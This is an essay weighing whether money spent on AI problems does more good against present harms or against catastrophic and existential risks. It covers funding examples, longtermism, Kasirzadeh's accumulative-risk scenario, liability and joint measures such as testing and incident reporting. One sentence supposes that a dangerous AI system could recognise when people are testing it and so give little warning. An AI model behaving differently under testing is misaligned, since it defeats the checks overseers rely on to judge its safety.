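Suppose a state has $1 million left in its budget for problems with AI. Fraud that uses AI costs its residents $2 billion a year, while a faulty program that cuts off people's disability benefits costs them $40 million a year. Banks and police already spend heavily on fighting fraud, and another $1 million would reduce it by only 0.1%, saving $2 million. Nobody has checked the benefits program, and a $1 million audit would prevent a quarter of its mistakes, saving $10 million. The state should pay for the audit,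 even though fraud is the bigger problem.

If a second audit would catch only another 2% of the original mistakes, it would save $800,000, and the next $1 million should go to fighting fraud. Fraud was the bigger problem throughout, but the best use of the money changed once the first audit had caught the mistakes that were easiest to find.

So neither camp can win an argument about funding just by showing its problem is bigger. But there are some general reasons to expect money to do more good on one side or the other.

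### The case for present harms

Present harms certainly exist, and we can see what was wrong with the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit without a theory about future machines. But we can know that a harm exists without knowing how large it is or what would reduce it. An expert whom Saeri and colleagues quote gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then become less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. Yet the alternative may be an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance doesn't cover, so it is unclear how many of them would live if doctors abandoned the formula.

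A better argument for working on near-term harms is that people can see whether their work helps. Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone on a face match alone, for example, and people can count later false arrests to see whether the rule works. Someone who pays for research on controlling superhuman AI may never learn whether it helped. People who can see their mistakes usually spend money better over time. But a funder who insists on feedback will ignore any disaster that happens only once. Nobody in 2019 could have measured how many lives a bigger stockpile of masks would save in the next pandemic, and by the time anyone could, masks were scarce.

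Many people also feel a stronger duty towards victims they can identify. They know Williams's name and that he has a wife and two daughters, but nobody can say who would die in a catastrophe. Some philosophers defend this feeling because they think it is worse to let one person suffer a great harm for certain than to expose many people to a small chance of the same harm, even if the expected number of victims is equal. But whether we can name the victims depends only on what we know. In January 2020, nobody could name the Americans who would go on to die of the coronavirus.

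Bristow and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement between the safety and ethics camps to their values. The safety camp's research mainly reflects utilitarian values, which favour protecting as many people as possible, including future generations. The ethics camp's research reflects prioritarian or egalitarian values, which favour helping people who are badly off or reducing inequality. Someone with those values might, for reasons of justice, fix a biased benefits program before dealing with a larger harm that would affect everyone equally.

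People already wronged through the use of AI also have a claim to redress, which possible victims of a future system don't. This is probably the best reason for putting present harms first, but the claim is mainly against whoever wronged them. Detroit owed Williams compensation no matter what else it could have done with the money. A foundation that had nothing to do with his arrest is freer to ask where its money would help most.

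### The case for severe future risks

The usual argument for putting catastrophe first is its scale. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If $1 million spent on present harms would save ten lives, the same money would save more lives on average if it reduced the risk of extinction by one part in eight million. Nobody could detect such a small effect, or even tell whether the money had made matters worse, for instance by helping companies build more powerful systems.

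A funder can avoid some of this difficulty by judging a whole research programme instead of a single grant. If $10 billion of research would cut the risk by a tenth, each $1 million would save 800 lives on average. But somebody still has to show that the research would cut the risk by anything like a tenth, and the size of the disaster is no evidence of that. Huw Price's rule that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities doesn't help either, because it doesn't address whether research would reduce the risk.

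Extinction would also be irreversible. Detroit could compensate Williams and change its rules, whereas after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate and nobody to learn from the mistake. Present harms can be irreversible too, as when a patient dies waiting for a kidney. Some precautions are also hard to undo. A government that gives one agency control over all advanced AI may struggle to take that power back. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for precautions that people can later drop, such as testing, than for those they can't.

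Neglect matters too, because early work on a problem usually achieves the most. But claims of neglect go out of date quickly. When Kate Crawford complained in 2016 that fears about superintelligence were a distraction, few people worked on either long-term or present harms. By 2026 several governments had institutes for testing the most powerful models, while broad protection against algorithmic discrimination had largely collapsed in the American states. Which problem is more neglected now depends on the country, and on whether we count researchers, money or laws. People may also neglect a problem because nobody has a promising idea for solving it, in which case another grant won't achieve much.

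Finally, people may have to act before the harm is visible. By the time American hospitals were filling up in March 2020, the coronavirus had been spreading for weeks. A dangerous AI system might give even less warning if it could recognize when people were testing it. But people who act early know the least about the threat. In 1976 the United States prepared for a swine flu epidemic that never came, and people who worried about AI in 2010 had little reason to expect that the leading systems would be language models. Early money is safest when spent on research, or on measures that would help with many kinds of AI.

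### Caring about catastrophe without longtermism

Putting catastrophe first doesn't require longtermism, since the 80 million expected deaths above are all among people alive today. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which leaves out far-future generations, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. Bristow and colleagues report the view that preventing an AI disaster is worthwhile whatever one thinks of the philosophy of the people who first worried about it.

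Longtermism changes some decisions. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. If only people alive today count, the second war is slightly worse, because it causes about 1% more deaths. To a longtermist it is vastly worse, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. A longtermist might therefore pay for a refuge in which a few thousand people could survive, while someone concerned only with people alive today would do far more for them by making the war less likely.

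Longtermism matters more when the danger is distant. A disaster in 2150 would kill hardly anyone alive now, so people who give little weight to later generations have little reason to prevent it. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is a century away but still wants to fund work on it ahead of present harms probably needs to care a lot about the far future.

### Proposals that reject the choice

Some writers think the choice arises less often than the two camps suppose. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that dividing the field this way is a mistake, partly because decisions made now constrain later ones. If courts let developers keep the programs that score defendants secret, for example, companies may come to regard secrecy as normal, and a later government may find it harder to inspect far more powerful systems. Bristow and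 colleagues find the same concern in both camps, which seem to agree that flaws in today's technology will be hard to remove later.

This is a good reason to think about precedents, but it doesn't mean that every present harm makes catastrophe more likely. Gregory Lewis, the biological risk researcher who criticized effective altruists' discussions of the pandemic, has also warned against "surprising and suspicious convergence", in which the best project for one goal also happens to be the best for another. Someone who wanted only to prevent extinction probably wouldn't start by campaigning against biased hiring software.

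In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher propose separating the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. For example, whether AI could help somebody make a pathogen is a different question from whether a company benefits when people talk about that risk. They fear that if the short-term and long-term camps keep fighting, nobody will manage either kind of risk properly. Their distinction would improve much of the argument about companies' motives, but it doesn't help a foundation decide between two good proposals.

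Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes that present harms could themselves build up into an existential catastrophe. In this "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until one more shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Most writers on the subject instead imagine what she calls a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superhuman AI suddenly overwhelms humanity.

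Her main example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer know what to believe, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The idea is that a healthier society could have recovered from the same attack.

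Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is a poor example of permanent collapse because most economies recovered within a few years. She also considers the objection that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact, and replies that this complexity is a reason to monitor them closely. That seems right, but her argument rests on a story about what could happen, and she says researchers still need to test the idea with simulations.

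If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms also helps prevent catastrophe. Priority would go to the harms that weaken society most, such as attacks on infrastructure and the loss of trust, and she accepts that not all social risks could contribute to a collapse. One man's wrongful arrest would rank low by that standard, and the best reason to prevent arrests like his is still the harm done to him and his family.

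### Measures that help with both, and two that conflict

Kasirzadeh recommends that governments combine central oversight of the most advanced AI with a network of bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find. Some simpler measures would also help with both present harms and severe risks.

Outside testing and incident reporting can help with both near-term and long-term harms. Independent testers with access to a company's model can check whether it judges people by their dialect as well as whether it helps people build weapons. If companies and police had to report serious failures, researchers could study break-ins by AI agents as well as false arrests without depending on journalists or on what companies choose to publish. These measures still take staff and money, so an agency could do one kind of test thoroughly and skimp on the other.

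For most of the 24 risks in Saeri and colleagues' study, the experts thought that users and the public were the most vulnerable, but that developers of general-purpose AI and governments were the most responsible for reducing the risks. A developer that slows down to make its product safer bears the cost itself, while everyone shares the benefit. Liability addresses this problem by making whoever is responsible for a harm pay for it. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that voluntary action by developers isn't enough and that AI needs enforceable rules, such as liability and mandatory insurance.

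Liability works better for present harms than for catastrophes. A city can compensate a man its police wrongly arrested, but hardly any company could pay for a million deaths, and after an extinction nobody would be alive to sue. Mandatory insurance partly solves this problem because insurers have a reason to demand precautions, but it can't cover a disaster that would bankrupt the insurer too.

Monitoring people's use of AI for signs of danger conflicts with protecting their privacy. A company that stores and scans users' conversations is more likely to catch someone designing a pathogen, but its records also contain other people's medical worries and political opinions, which hackers could steal or a government could demand. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, bioterrorism and mass surveillance both help weaken society, so even someone who accepts her whole account would have to decide how much of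 one to risk to reduce the other. A company could compromise by quickly deleting most conversations and keeping only those its software flags as dangerous, though it would then miss some dangerous users and a stranger would still read what some innocent users wrote.
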